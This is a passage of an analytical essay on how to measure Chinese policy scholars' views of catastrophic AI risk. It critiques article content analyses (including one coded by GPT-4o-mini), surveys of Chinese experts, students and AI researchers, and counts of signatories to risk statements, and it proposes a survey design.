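Suppose two people repeated Zhu's review with a category for catastrophic risk, and each coded the same 100 articles.

| | Coder B: catastrophic risk | Coder B: other |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: catastrophic risk** | 5 | 5 |
| **Coder A: other** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 articles out of 100. This sounds impressive, but 85 of the 90 are articles that both of them left unmarked. If each coder had scattered ten marks at random, both would have marked a given article with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would have marked it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would have agreed 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

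kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most content analysts would respond to a kappa of 0.44 by rewriting the coding rules and starting again. If each coder had marked half of the articles, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, because they would agree on only 50% by chance. If one coder had marked none of the 100 articles and the other had marked 10, they would still agree on 90, but kappa would be zero.

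Both coders report that 10% of articles discuss catastrophic risk, but they agree on only five articles, and 15 were accepted by at least one of them. The share is therefore 5% if both coders must accept an article and 15% if one is enough, which is a wide range for a rare opinion.

Coders could easily disagree about how to classify an article's view of catastrophic AI risk. In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025) offers a theory of how countries compete and cooperate over AI. Qi is an associate professor of international relations at Peking University, and so a policy scholar by any definition. The literature review mentions loss of control (失控) in a single clause and cites three Western works for it, one of which is about malicious use. Qi's own high-risk class includes military uses, power grids, medical care, sensitive personal data and serious deepfake incidents, and Qi writes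 that such risks could have catastrophic consequences (灾难性后果).

A coder looking for "very large-scale harm" would probably include this article, but one looking for AI that escapes human control might reject it, or might include it because of the one clause. Neither could record how likely Qi thinks a catastrophe is, because Qi chose to grade risks by severity and leave out probability. The written coding rules would have to specify which scenarios count, whether a passing mention is enough, and how to code an author who raises a danger only to dismiss it.

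### A language model as the coder

Of the studies of Chinese journals described here, Jiang's (2025) University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, comes closest to counting loss of control. Jiang compared Chinese articles in CNKI with articles by researchers in the European Union, all from 2015 to 2024. A search of CNKI for articles on AI and either 伦理 (ethics) or 道德 (morality) returned 2,339. To keep the Chinese articles from far outnumbering the European ones, Jiang retained nearly all of the science articles but, in the larger groups of social science articles, only the 30% ranked most relevant. That left 844 Chinese articles (705 in social science) and 598 European ones.

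Jiang then had GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, read each article and answer yes or no to whether it discussed each of 29 topics. Two of these bear on catastrophe:

- "Uncontrollability" means AI behaviour that is unpredictable or uncontrollable and "transcends human understanding or control". Ordinary complaints that nobody can explain an algorithm's decisions might qualify.
- "Severe harms" means significant physical or psychological harm, along with safety risks such as lethal autonomous weapons. One person's psychological injury from a chatbot might qualify.

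Jiang found that Chinese articles discussed uncontrollability more than European ones did, and that discussion of it was declining in Europe. Chinese scientists also wrote about severe harms more in 2020–2024 than in 2015–2019. Jiang suggests that scientists see the dangers sooner because they understand the technology. However, only 174 of the 1,442 articles from both regions date from the earlier period, so the evidence for a trend is limited.

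To check the model, Jiang compared its answers with hand annotations of 78 articles, ten from each combination of region, subject and period where ten existed. The score was F1, which combines the share of the model's yeses that the annotations confirmed with the share of annotated yeses that the model found. Jiang set the pass mark at 0.65. (The two coders in the example above would score 0.50 against each other.) About 72% of the Chinese results passed, counting each topic in each group separately. Jiang lists Chinese social science from 2020 to 2024, which would include recent policy scholars, as the group with the worst results, with an average F1 of 0.38.

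On several topics the model said yes too often. Jiang suspects the question, which did not say that a topic had to be central to the article. Over-marking does the most damage to rare topics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles really discuss loss of control, and a model catches 45 of them but wrongly marks one in ten of the other 950. It reports 45 + 95 = 140 articles, nearly three times the true number. An analyst who knows both error rates can work back to the truth:

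true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

Jiang's correction instead scores each yes as 1 and each no as 0, multiplies the score by the proportion of answers the model got right for that topic in that group, and turns any result of 0.5 or more back into a yes. If the model was right at least half the time, every yes for that topic in that group stays. Otherwise, every yes becomes a no. A count of 140 could therefore stay at 140 or fall to zero, but it could not become 50. The better formula would not have helped much either, because ten hand-annotated articles in a group are too few to measure error rates on a rare topic.

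The contrast between China and Europe is more reliable than any single Chinese percentage because the same model classified both sets of articles, though in different languages. But it only compares what articles mention. The model checked whether an article discusses uncontrollability, so an article arguing that the fear is overblown should also count.

### Two readings of the military literature

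Two researchers have counted articles on military AI, where the catastrophe discussed is usually a war. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched CNKI for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon" in the title or abstract. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), he read 130 relevant articles in full and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI.

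Bresnick found that many of the 59 articles questioned whether AI systems were explainable, predictable or controllable enough for war, and warned of unwanted outbreaks or escalations of wars and of autonomous systems striking civilians or friendly forces. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* goes further, saying that "many Chinese defense experts" fear rapid, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic escalation, including nuclear escalation. Bresnick also writes that "the majority of experts who discuss the shortcomings of AI systems" question whether anyone can use them responsibly at present. That majority covers only experts who discussed shortcomings, and he chose the articles because they raised obstacles, so they are useful evidence that some Chinese defence writers have these fears but poor evidence of how common the fears are.

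Few of these writers are policy scholars. Affiliates of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of the 59 articles, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Academics at civilian universities wrote 12, and some of those may be engineers. The other 11 articles came from companies, a ministry or authors with no stated affiliation.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a paper in Lancaster University's repository, gives a different impression of what looks like the same literature. It uses text-analysis software to count words in 140 CNKI articles from 1988 to 2022 with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title, more than 800,000 characters in total. The United States appears in 90 of the articles and is named more often than all other countries combined. The paper concludes that Chinese strategists treat America as a benchmark and a model, and that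 caution about military AI is "rarely reflected" in the articles, which overwhelmingly urge China to act.

Both descriptions can be right. Articles with "strategic stability" in the abstract are more likely to dwell on escalation than articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title, many of which survey what new weapons can do. Bresnick then concentrated on articles that discussed difficulties, and treated an author's recommendation, such as a call for better testing, as a sign that the author saw a weakness. Inferring worry from recommendations is reasonable because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, but it finds more worry than counting words would. In the cautious article that the Lancaster paper quotes, Li Hao and Du Yanbo feared that hasty adoption would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA, not that it would cause a catastrophe.

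The Lancaster paper describes AI as an existential threat to humankind in its own conclusion, citing a warning by AI scientists. It does not attribute that view to the 140 articles, though a reader looking for Chinese views on existential risk could easily mistake it for a finding about them.

### Maps of the literature

Du Yan of Sun Yat-sen University and Yuan Chihping of Guangzhou Xinhua University mapped the literature instead of coding it, using CiteSpace, a program that plots links among publications. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Risks in Social Science Research* (Du and Yuan, 2022) concludes that scholars mainly analyse four kinds of AI risk: technical, ethical, social and existential. Unlike Zhu, Du and Yuan give existential risk its own heading. However, they describe their subject as social science research without limiting it to China, so the heading may reflect the work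 of foreign authors more than that of Chinese ones.

*Characteristics and Trends of the Network Structure in AI Ethics Research* (Yu and Lei, 2024) covers only China and examines the network structure of CNKI articles on AI ethics. Network studies usually trace which keywords appear together or which authors and institutions work together. If 失控 ("loss of control") were central to a keyword network, that would mean the word connects many articles, but not necessarily that their authors were frightened. A dispute over whether the danger is real could also make the word central.

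### What a search leaves out

Any survey of Chinese policy scholars on AI risk should include Qi's article, whose title refers to a risk theory of international AI relations. It appeared in 2025, after all of the corpora end, but all four searches would probably have missed it even if they had covered that year. Its title, abstract and keywords contain neither 伦理 nor 道德, so Zhu and Jiang would probably not have found it. 军事 is in the abstract but not the title, so the article falls outside the Lancaster corpus. Bresnick's search would also have missed it, because the title and abstract don't contain "deterrence", "strategic stability" or "weapon".

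A search using Bresnick's terms would find the article on American military AI and strategic stability described earlier, but the Lancaster rule would miss it because its title uses 军备 ("armaments") instead of the required 军事 ("military").

Zhu acknowledges that the search omitted articles about "governance" (治理), a term Chinese scholars often use where a foreigner would expect "ethics". The search also left out essays that influential scholars write for company channels, such as the Tencent Research Institute's. Only seven of Zhu's 262 articles had an author from the natural or technical sciences, so the sample mostly avoids the usual confusion between AI scientists and policy scholars.

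The same search can return different numbers of results over time. Zhu got 328 results in January 2021 and again in March, 332 in July, and many more the following January. A CNKI employee explained that journals sometimes submit articles late or ask for a delay. Zhu suspects that editors put the articles they consider important online first. If so, an early search over-represents those articles.

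None of these corpora extends past 2024, and none focuses on the policy and international relations journals where scholars like Qi publish. Bresnick's corpus and the Lancaster paper's both end in 2022, before the Chinese debate about frontier AI had really begun. A researcher with modest resources could fill this gap by choosing a fixed list of such journals and having two people code each article on AI published since 2023. The coding sheet would need separate categories for authors who reject the idea of catastrophic AI risk and those who mention it only in a literature review.

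### Articles and the people who write them

Even an accurate count of articles can misstate how many scholars raise a risk, because some scholars write more than others. For example, if 10 scholars each write five articles that warn about loss of control, and 50 others each write one article that doesn't mention it, half of the articles contain the warning but only one in six scholars has given it. The count can also understate the share of scholars who give the warning if the prolific ones write about data protection instead. Zhu recorded 376 first and second authors for 262 articles, but did so article by article, so the same person may be counted several times.

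Co-authorship also makes opinions hard to count. When a professor and two students publish a warning together, an analyst can record one opinion or three, but the warning may mainly reflect the views of whoever drafted it.

An article's silence on catastrophic risk is harder to interpret than repetition. A lawyer writing about copyright in AI-generated images has no reason to mention extinction, so counting the article as "not concerned" would treat its subject as its author's opinion. Even if all 88 agency entries in Zhu's figures were separate articles warning of catastrophe, a far too generous assumption, the bounds that apply to collected statements would put the share of articles whose authors are worried between 34% and 100%, because Zhu did not count dismissals.

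A study organised by scholar instead of by article would count an author's repeated warnings only once and show any change in their views between 2020 and 2025. It would still not reveal the views of the many people who never raise the subject.

### Newspapers and social media

Newspaper articles are weaker evidence of scholars' opinions than journal articles are. The editors of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, decide what to commission and when to run it, so a rise in its articles on AI risk would be evidence about the leadership's priorities. Scientists and scholars do write for the party press, as Gao Wen did in 2023, but counting articles cannot show whether an author wrote from conviction or at an editor's request. Reports by CGTN, the state broadcaster for foreign audiences, are weaker evidence still. Measuring how often they present AI with pride, hope or fear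 would show the tone that CGTN's producers choose for foreigners.

Journals have this problem too. Over three-quarters of the 59 articles Bresnick studied appeared in publications run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. Zhu found that scholars took their examples of unethical AI mostly from foreign companies, with 41 references to Google and 32 to Facebook but only eight to ByteDance and five to Baidu, despite several Chinese scandals. Zhu could not tell whether the scholars had avoided the Chinese cases or the journals had filtered them out. The same uncertainty would apply to a low count of warnings about Chinese AI.

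Social media posts pass through fewer editors, and some of the authors are academics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a content analysis of a large sample of posts on WeChat's blog-like public accounts and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Most of the WeChat authors came from academia, the media or industry, while most Zhihu authors were members of the public. The posts raised a broad range of concerns. This is apparently the study by Mao and Shi-Kupfer that Zhu compares with an earlier one by Zeng and colleagues. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found many people online worried about humanity's long-term future, whereas Zeng and colleagues found mostly talk of AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

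Zhu offers two explanations for the contradiction: the researchers searched different platforms, and discussion of AI ethics had taken off only recently. The mix of authors could matter as much, since a sample with more Zhihu posts includes more members of the public and fewer professors. Scholars' views could be isolated by keeping only the WeChat posts written by policy scholars. That sample would be small and limited to scholars who like writing for a general readership, who are probably more likely than their department colleagues to hold strong views about AI.

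## Surveys of Chinese experts and of groups near them

Article counts leave out scholars who never write about catastrophic risk. A survey can reach them, because sceptics and uninterested people get the same questions as everyone else. Nobody appears to have published such a survey of Chinese policy scholars. Researchers have instead polled related groups: a mix of Chinese professionals in 2021, a smaller mix in 2023, students at two Beijing universities in 2024, and AI researchers around the world.

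### The "Strong AI" survey

The closest thing to a poll of Chinese experts is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng Yi, one of the scientists Wasil and Durgin quote, and Kang Sun. Zeng founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, where Sun is his colleague. The paper, released in 2023, reports 1,032 people's answers to 13 questions, collected between 18 May and 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

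The questionnaire used "Strong AI" to mean both artificial general intelligence, which matches humans in every respect, and superintelligence, which surpasses them. Most of the main questions, such as "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?", could be answered yes or no. A respondent who feared superintelligence but not human-level AI could explain this only in the open questions.

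Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on WeChat, China's main messaging app, through their own feeds and groups of friends, so anyone with the link could take part. The Beijing Academy of AI and three professional societies, for computing, AI and automation, also invited eminent members. Zeng and Sun give 63 as both the number invited and the number of eminent participants, so either everyone accepted or the first figure counts only those who did.

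Sharing the link this way made it easy to collect a thousand answers, but nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, so the survey has no response rate. People who hear about a questionnaire from friends of AI ethics researchers probably think about AI ethics more than their colleagues do. Scholars who found the idea of Strong AI silly had little reason to take the survey.

| Field | Share of respondents | Number of people |
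|---|---|---|
| AI scholars | 14.15% | 146 |
| AI research and development in industry and elsewhere | 14.73% | 152 |
| Other natural sciences | 27.33% | 282 |
| Scholars in the humanities and social sciences | 5.33% | 55 |
| Other professions | 38.47% | 397 |

More than 76% of the AI scholars and developers thought Strong AI could be achieved, and respondents in the other fields gave similar answers. Across all respondents, 77.13% said people should develop it and 68.41% said it poses an existential risk. About 69% thought humans would be willing to live in harmony with Strong AI, and about as many thought Strong AI could live in harmony with humans.

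The percentages correspond to 796 people in favour of development and 706 who saw an existential risk, so at least 470 people (796 + 706 − 1,032), or 46% of the total, must have said both. The two answers need not conflict, because these respondents may have thought the risk small, manageable or worth running. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 90% can both truthfully answer that Strong AI "poses" the risk. The 68% figure therefore shows only how many respondents thought the scenario possible if somebody builds Strong AI.

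Zeng and Sun also asked an open question about what risks Strong AI poses. Respondents most often mentioned problems that come from being unable to control it, and some mentioned enslavement and "machine tyranny". Many wrote about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Zeng and Sun do not say how many people gave each answer.

The eminent scientists hardly differed from the other respondents. About 72% of them saw an existential risk and about 79% wanted Strong AI developed. The 72% figure fits 44 people out of 61, compared with 42 at the average rate for all respondents. The scientists were recruited more carefully than the rest of the sample, because organisations invited them, but they are fellows of scientific societies, not policy scholars.

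### The 55 scholars of the humanities and social sciences

The respondents closest to policy scholars were the 55 from the humanities and social sciences. Of these, 35 (63.64%) said that people should develop Strong AI, the lowest share of any group. Among all other respondents, 761 of 977 (78%) said so, about 14 points more.

Zeng and Sun conclude that scholars in the humanities and social sciences are more concerned about ethics and safety. Their other results are consistent with this. People outside AI were more likely than AI professionals to say that Strong AI poses an existential risk, and the humanities and social science scholars were slightly less hopeful about coexistence. But the question on development did not collect reasons in a countable form, so a "no" may not reflect concern about ethics or safety. A sociologist, for example, might say no because the money would do more good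 in hospitals.

The estimate of the gap is also imprecise. If the 1,032 people had been a random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from about 1 to 27 points. The sample was not random, so even this wide interval understates the uncertainty. A group of 55 is more likely than a group of 282 to come out highest or lowest by chance.

Disbelief in Strong AI could explain part of the difference on existential risk. AI scholars, developers and natural scientists were more likely than humanities scholars to say that nobody will ever achieve Strong AI. Some AI professionals may therefore seem less worried because they think Strong AI is impossible, not because they expect it to be safe.

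"Humanities and social sciences" includes philosophers, historians, economists and linguists as well as lawyers and specialists in international relations. If a fifth of the 55 worked on law, governance or security, there would be only 11 policy scholars, and each one's answer would move their result by nine percentage points. The survey suggests that opinion differs by field, which is a reason not to assume that China's policy scholars share the views of its AI scientists, but it provides no separate figure for policy scholars.

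### The poll on the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Some signatories were Chinese, but the list of signatories does not include people who read the letter and disagreed. Zeng, Sun and two colleagues put the proposal to a wider group in an anonymous online questionnaire. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports the answers of 566 people who had completed it by 4 April. They came from most of China's provinces and from many fields, including AI, medicine, psychology and the humanities.

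On the pause itself, the answers divided as follows:

- 27.39% supported it for systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all research into large models.
- 30.57% did not support it.
- 29.51% did not believe that a pause would be effective.

These add up to 93%, and the report does not describe the answers of the other 39 people. The last option is about whether a pause would work, so the 167 people who chose it could either favour or oppose one. Someone might want a pause, for example, but expect it to fail because companies would cheat. The share who favoured some kind of pause in principle could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 63%, before counting the missing 39.

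People in the humanities and social sciences, like those in psychology and medicine, supported a pause more often than those in AI and computer science. The report gives 45.71% in one place as the share of the pause's opponents who work on large models, and in another as the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. Only the second is possible, because 32 out of 70 people is 45.71%, but no whole number of the 173 opponents is. The report also says that 0.15% of participants commented on competition between nations, which would be less than one person.

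Respondents were also asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Overall, 90.81% supported this, as did 81.43% of those working on large models. The answers add almost no evidence about views of catastrophic risk, because few people would reject so general a proposal and a respondent could agree while thinking only of privacy or offensive content.

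### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li ran the largest of the later Chinese polls on 18–20 April 2024 (Corvino and Li 2024, *Survey*, in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief). They reached 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University through "Treehole" (树洞), a pair of online boards, each open only to its university's current students. They paid each respondent a random sum of between 3 and 20 yuan and checked the university and internet address each one gave.

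Recruiting through the board was better than using an open link, because outsiders could not easily answer and payment through WeChat accounts stopped anyone from answering repeatedly. But the sample still included only students who happened to be on the board in those three days and wanted to answer, so it may differ from the student body in ways that Corvino and Li's only check, a comparison of gender ratios, would not detect.

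Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI "will do more good than harm for society", and 7.49% disagreed. The Chinese public was similarly optimistic in a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Only 35.16% of the students supported a worldwide six-month pause in the development of large AI systems, and 43.29% opposed it.

The article gives the share of students who wanted the government to regulate AI as 31% in its summary and 85.3% in its body. The body figure is right, because the body also reports 6.03% against and 8.65% neutral or uncertain, and the three figures add up to 100%. To two decimal places the correct figure is 85.31%, so the summary seems to have lost the digits before the decimal point. The same thing happened to the share who thought that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States,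 which is 60.7% in the body and 7% in the summary. Anyone who quotes only the summary would wrongly report that most of these students do not want regulation.

Corvino and Li make a smaller error in describing their sample, giving Tsinghua 50.39% of the students and Peking University 49.61% when, by their own counts, the shares are reversed. They also write that about 90% of participants in the Strong AI survey thought Strong AI would appear only after 2120. But 89.08% is the total for every date that Zeng and Sun offered, from the earliest up to and including "after 2120", and the most popular single answer was 2050. The rest presumably answered "never". The misreading is understandable, because Zeng and Sun's summary is confusing on this point, but it makes the Chinese respondents look far more sceptical about timing than they were.

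### Last among extinctions, second among AI's dangers

Corvino and Li asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. They also asked how worried the students were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". 17.32% agreed that AI could pose such a threat, 63.71% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure.

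In the remaining question, respondents ranked AI's own risks by how much each concerned them. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes (26.64%), and existential risk came second. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, but still ranked above political tension, inequality and bias.

So the students ranked the same danger last in one question and near the top in another on the same questionnaire. These answers are consistent, because a threat can be less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still be among the worst things AI might do. But a ranking depends largely on which alternatives the question lists. An analyst who saw only one of these results would get a very different idea of how seriously the students took the danger, depending on which one it was, and the same would be true of a poll of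 scholars.

Corvino and Li borrowed much of their questionnaire from Rethink Priorities, an American research group. When the group earlier asked adults in the United States a nearly identical question, AI also came last.

### Why students are a weak stand-in for scholars

The best argument for paying attention to these students is that some of them will become policy scholars or officials. Corvino and Li make this argument too, writing that many graduates of the two universities will be very influential. But these students won't be part of the elite until the 2040s, and their opinions will have changed by then.

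Scholars who work on AI governance have usually read some of the arguments about loss of control and talked to people on either side. They also have positions to defend, ministries to advise and colleagues who will read what they write. A chemistry student answering a poll on a phone for a few yuan has not thought about the subject before. That unfamiliarity might make the student less worried than the scholars, or more worried because of ideas picked up from films.

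The students' field also matters, but the published results group them by university, not by field. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students and were less inclined to think that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. If familiarity with AI or scientific training explains this difference, students of law or international relations might also differ from the average. To measure by how much, Corvino and Li would have needed to ask for each student's subject and recruit enough students in each one.

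Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities in Beijing do not represent the country, and that the students may have given answers they thought socially acceptable, particularly because they had to supply a WeChat account to be paid. The results also don't measure the views of the students' professors.

### AI researchers around the world

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the best-known survey of expert opinion on AI's long-run dangers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest results, which were collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the team sent invitations to 19,874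 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Of the researchers, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Unlike yes-or-no answers, these estimates show how much of the group holds an extreme view.

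Neither the announcement nor Portfolio's summary gives a separate result for China, but there are some related results from earlier rounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which mostly concerns the 2023 survey, reports that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average. Those who replied expected machines to overtake humans sooner than other respondents did, and gave a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives separate results for China from the 2016 round, but on timing rather than risk. Researchers who had studied in China gave a median forecast of 28 years until machines outperform humans at every task, compared with 76 years among those who had studied in the United States.

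The higher figure for Asia may not hold for China, because "Asia" also includes India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Where someone took a first degree also doesn't reliably show where they now live. A Tsinghua graduate who works at a laboratory in California counts as Asian in these results, but the Chinese government is unlikely to ask for that person's advice.

The people surveyed are not policy scholars. To qualify, a person must have published in a venue such as NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where specialists in nuclear strategy or administrative law almost never appear. Even a representative figure for China would therefore describe the views of machine-learning researchers.

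### What newer polls add

Two newer studies, both from 2026, cover international groups. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% said they were most worried about existential risk, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

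AI Impacts criticises this survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for its own 2023 round, and for choosing whom to invite in a way that outsiders cannot check. AI Impacts has an obvious interest in the comparison, and its own response rate fell to 10% in the latest round. But its criticism of how people were chosen applies equally to every Chinese survey described here.

The other study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see how the group answered, and then answer again. It asked 272 experts to prioritise risks from AI, a task much closer to what a study of policy scholars needs. But only 17 of the 211 who gave a region came from Asia, and the breakdown does not list China separately. Even if all 17 were Chinese policy scholars, each would account for about six percentage points of any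 result.

These surveys did not measure the same opinion, so their results cannot be compared directly. Differences in wording alone greatly change how concerned respondents appear.

| What the researchers asked | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Strong AI pose an existential risk? | Mixed group in China, 2021 | 68% said that it does | Zeng and Sun |
| How worried are you that AI could threaten the human race? | Students in Beijing, 2024 | 17% agreed that it could | Corvino and Li |
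| How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of 10% | Portfolio |
| How concerning is powerful AI with badly set goals over the next 30 years? | The same AI researchers | 46% said substantially or extremely | Portfolio |
| What worries you most about AI? | AI researchers, results published 2026 | 3% named existential risk | Responsible AI UK |

The 46% and the 3% both come from AI researchers, and they are compatible because a person can be seriously concerned about badly set goals and still name disinformation when asked for one main worry. The 68% and the 17% both come from China, but the surveys differed in year, respondents and questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 51-point gap is a real difference of opinion. The 2021 question also assumed Strong AI, though half of the students doubted that Strong AI would ever arrive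 or were unsure.

The Chinese results are also old. The most recent is from April 2024, and the two that report separately on people in the humanities and social sciences are from 2021 and 2023. In the AI Impacts series, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese policy scholars' views may have changed as quickly, or they may not have changed at all.

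### Polling China's scholars of international relations

The absence of a survey of policy scholars does not mean that such people refuse to answer questionnaires. For *How China Sees the World* (2019), Huiyun Feng, Kai He and Xiaojun Li surveyed Chinese scholars of international relations every year from 2014 to 2017 at the annual conference of the Chinese Community of Political Science and International Studies in Beijing. The scholars answered questions about China's power, its relations with the United States and other major countries, and its place in the international system, all of which are politically sensitive subjects.

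Feng, He and Li also analysed articles in China's leading international relations journals, to compare what scholars wrote with their survey answers. Nobody has made this comparison for AI risk. It would help with the gaps in published work that weaken the content analyses, because a scholar who has never published on loss of control could still answer a survey question about it.

A conference survey does not reach the whole profession. Scholars who teach at poorer universities or cannot get travel money are less likely to attend, and those who do attend may be better connected than average. A lawyer who works on AI would probably go to a different conference. A conference survey still has two advantages over a survey link shared on WeChat. The organisers know who registered, and the researchers can return each year with the same questions.

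### What a survey on AI risk would need

The hardest part would be choosing the sampling frame, the list of people from which the researcher draws a sample. The researcher could use the staff pages of a fixed set of law schools, international relations departments, public policy schools and think tanks, or list everyone who has published at least two articles on AI in a fixed set of policy journals since 2023. The staff list would include many people who have never worked on AI, though an opening question could filter them out. The author list would be shorter and more relevant, but it would miss scholars who advise officials and rarely publish.

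*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers a model for deciding who qualifies for a survey. Participants needed either two years of professional work on AI risk or three substantive publications, and most had both. In China, the rule should cover work on AI policy in general, because requiring work on AI risk would exclude scholars who work on AI and think the risk is exaggerated.

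The population is probably small enough for researchers to contact everyone. If there were 600 eligible scholars and a random 200 answered, the survey's estimate for an evenly divided opinion would be within about six points of the true share. In practice the 200 would not be random, because some people refuse, and the error could be much larger if refusal is related to opinion.

The wording of the invitation can reduce this problem. AI Impacts described the topic of its 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress", so that researchers who dislike the subject of risk would not rule themselves out. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, which suggests that the questions on extinction did not drive many people away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also took steps to measure participation bias among the 2,778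 respondents. Chinese researchers could do the same by comparing the institutions, ages and fields of respondents and non-respondents.

Scholars are harder to keep anonymous than students at a large university because there are fewer of them. A think tank may have only one professor over 50 who works on nuclear strategy and AI, so a survey that asks for institution, age, field and gender could identify that person even without a name. Researchers would have to collect only broad categories, which would limit how well they could check the sample. They should also avoid paying respondents through WeChat, and might hand out paper forms at a conference and collect them in a box. For the most sensitive questions, they could use a list experiment, in which respondents report how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones.

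The questions themselves should keep likelihood and ranking apart and name a scenario each time. A draft might ask the following:

1. Could people lose the ability to stop or correct an advanced AI system, with deaths on the scale of a major war as a result?
2. What is the chance of that happening by 2050: below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, 10–50% or above 50%?
3. How does this danger rank against AI-assisted bioterrorism, escalation between nuclear powers, mass unemployment, disinformation and data leaks?
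4. How does it rank against nuclear war, climate change and pandemics?
5. Which measures should China support now, and which should it support only if other countries do the same?

The second question uses bands because people unused to probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. The bands separate a scholar who thinks the chance is one in 2,000 from one who thinks it is one in 20. But people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so a random half of the respondents could type in their own number instead. The third and fourth questions ask for two rankings because the students' answers changed so much with the list of rivals. Each question also needs "don't know" and "I reject the question" as options. Without the option to reject the question, Dong Ting, who thinks nobody can settle which AI danger is greatest, would have to skip it or give a false answer.

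The wording would need testing in Chinese before use. Asking about 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security) would invite answers about data security and content controls, and 失控 (loss of control) could mean an ordinary malfunction. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people explain aloud what they think each one means as they answer. A dozen such interviews with scholars of law, international relations and public policy would show whether scholars in the three fields had the same scenario in mind.

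## Counts of Chinese signatories to risk statements

Between March 2023 and June 2026, people based in mainland China signed at least nine public texts about severe AI risk. Anyone can look up who signed, which isn't possible with an anonymous online questionnaire. But the lists record only agreement, so they don't show how many people disagreed.

### The texts and how people came to sign them

The public could sign the earliest text, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has 31,810 signatures. Signers asked laboratories to pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Chinese signers include Zeng Yi, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by MIRI, an American institute that studies extinction risk, and Huang Tiejun, according to Logogram's essay on Chinese scientists.

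In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Staff checked each signer's identity by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

At each of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a few dozen Chinese and foreign experts meet for two or three days to discuss AI risk and sign a joint statement. Only attendees can sign, so the organisers' guest list limits who can appear. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, and four more have followed.

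*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the politics scholar Gao Qiqi. Authorship usually implies more responsibility for a text than signing a petition does, but with so many authors it is hard to know who insisted on which sentence.

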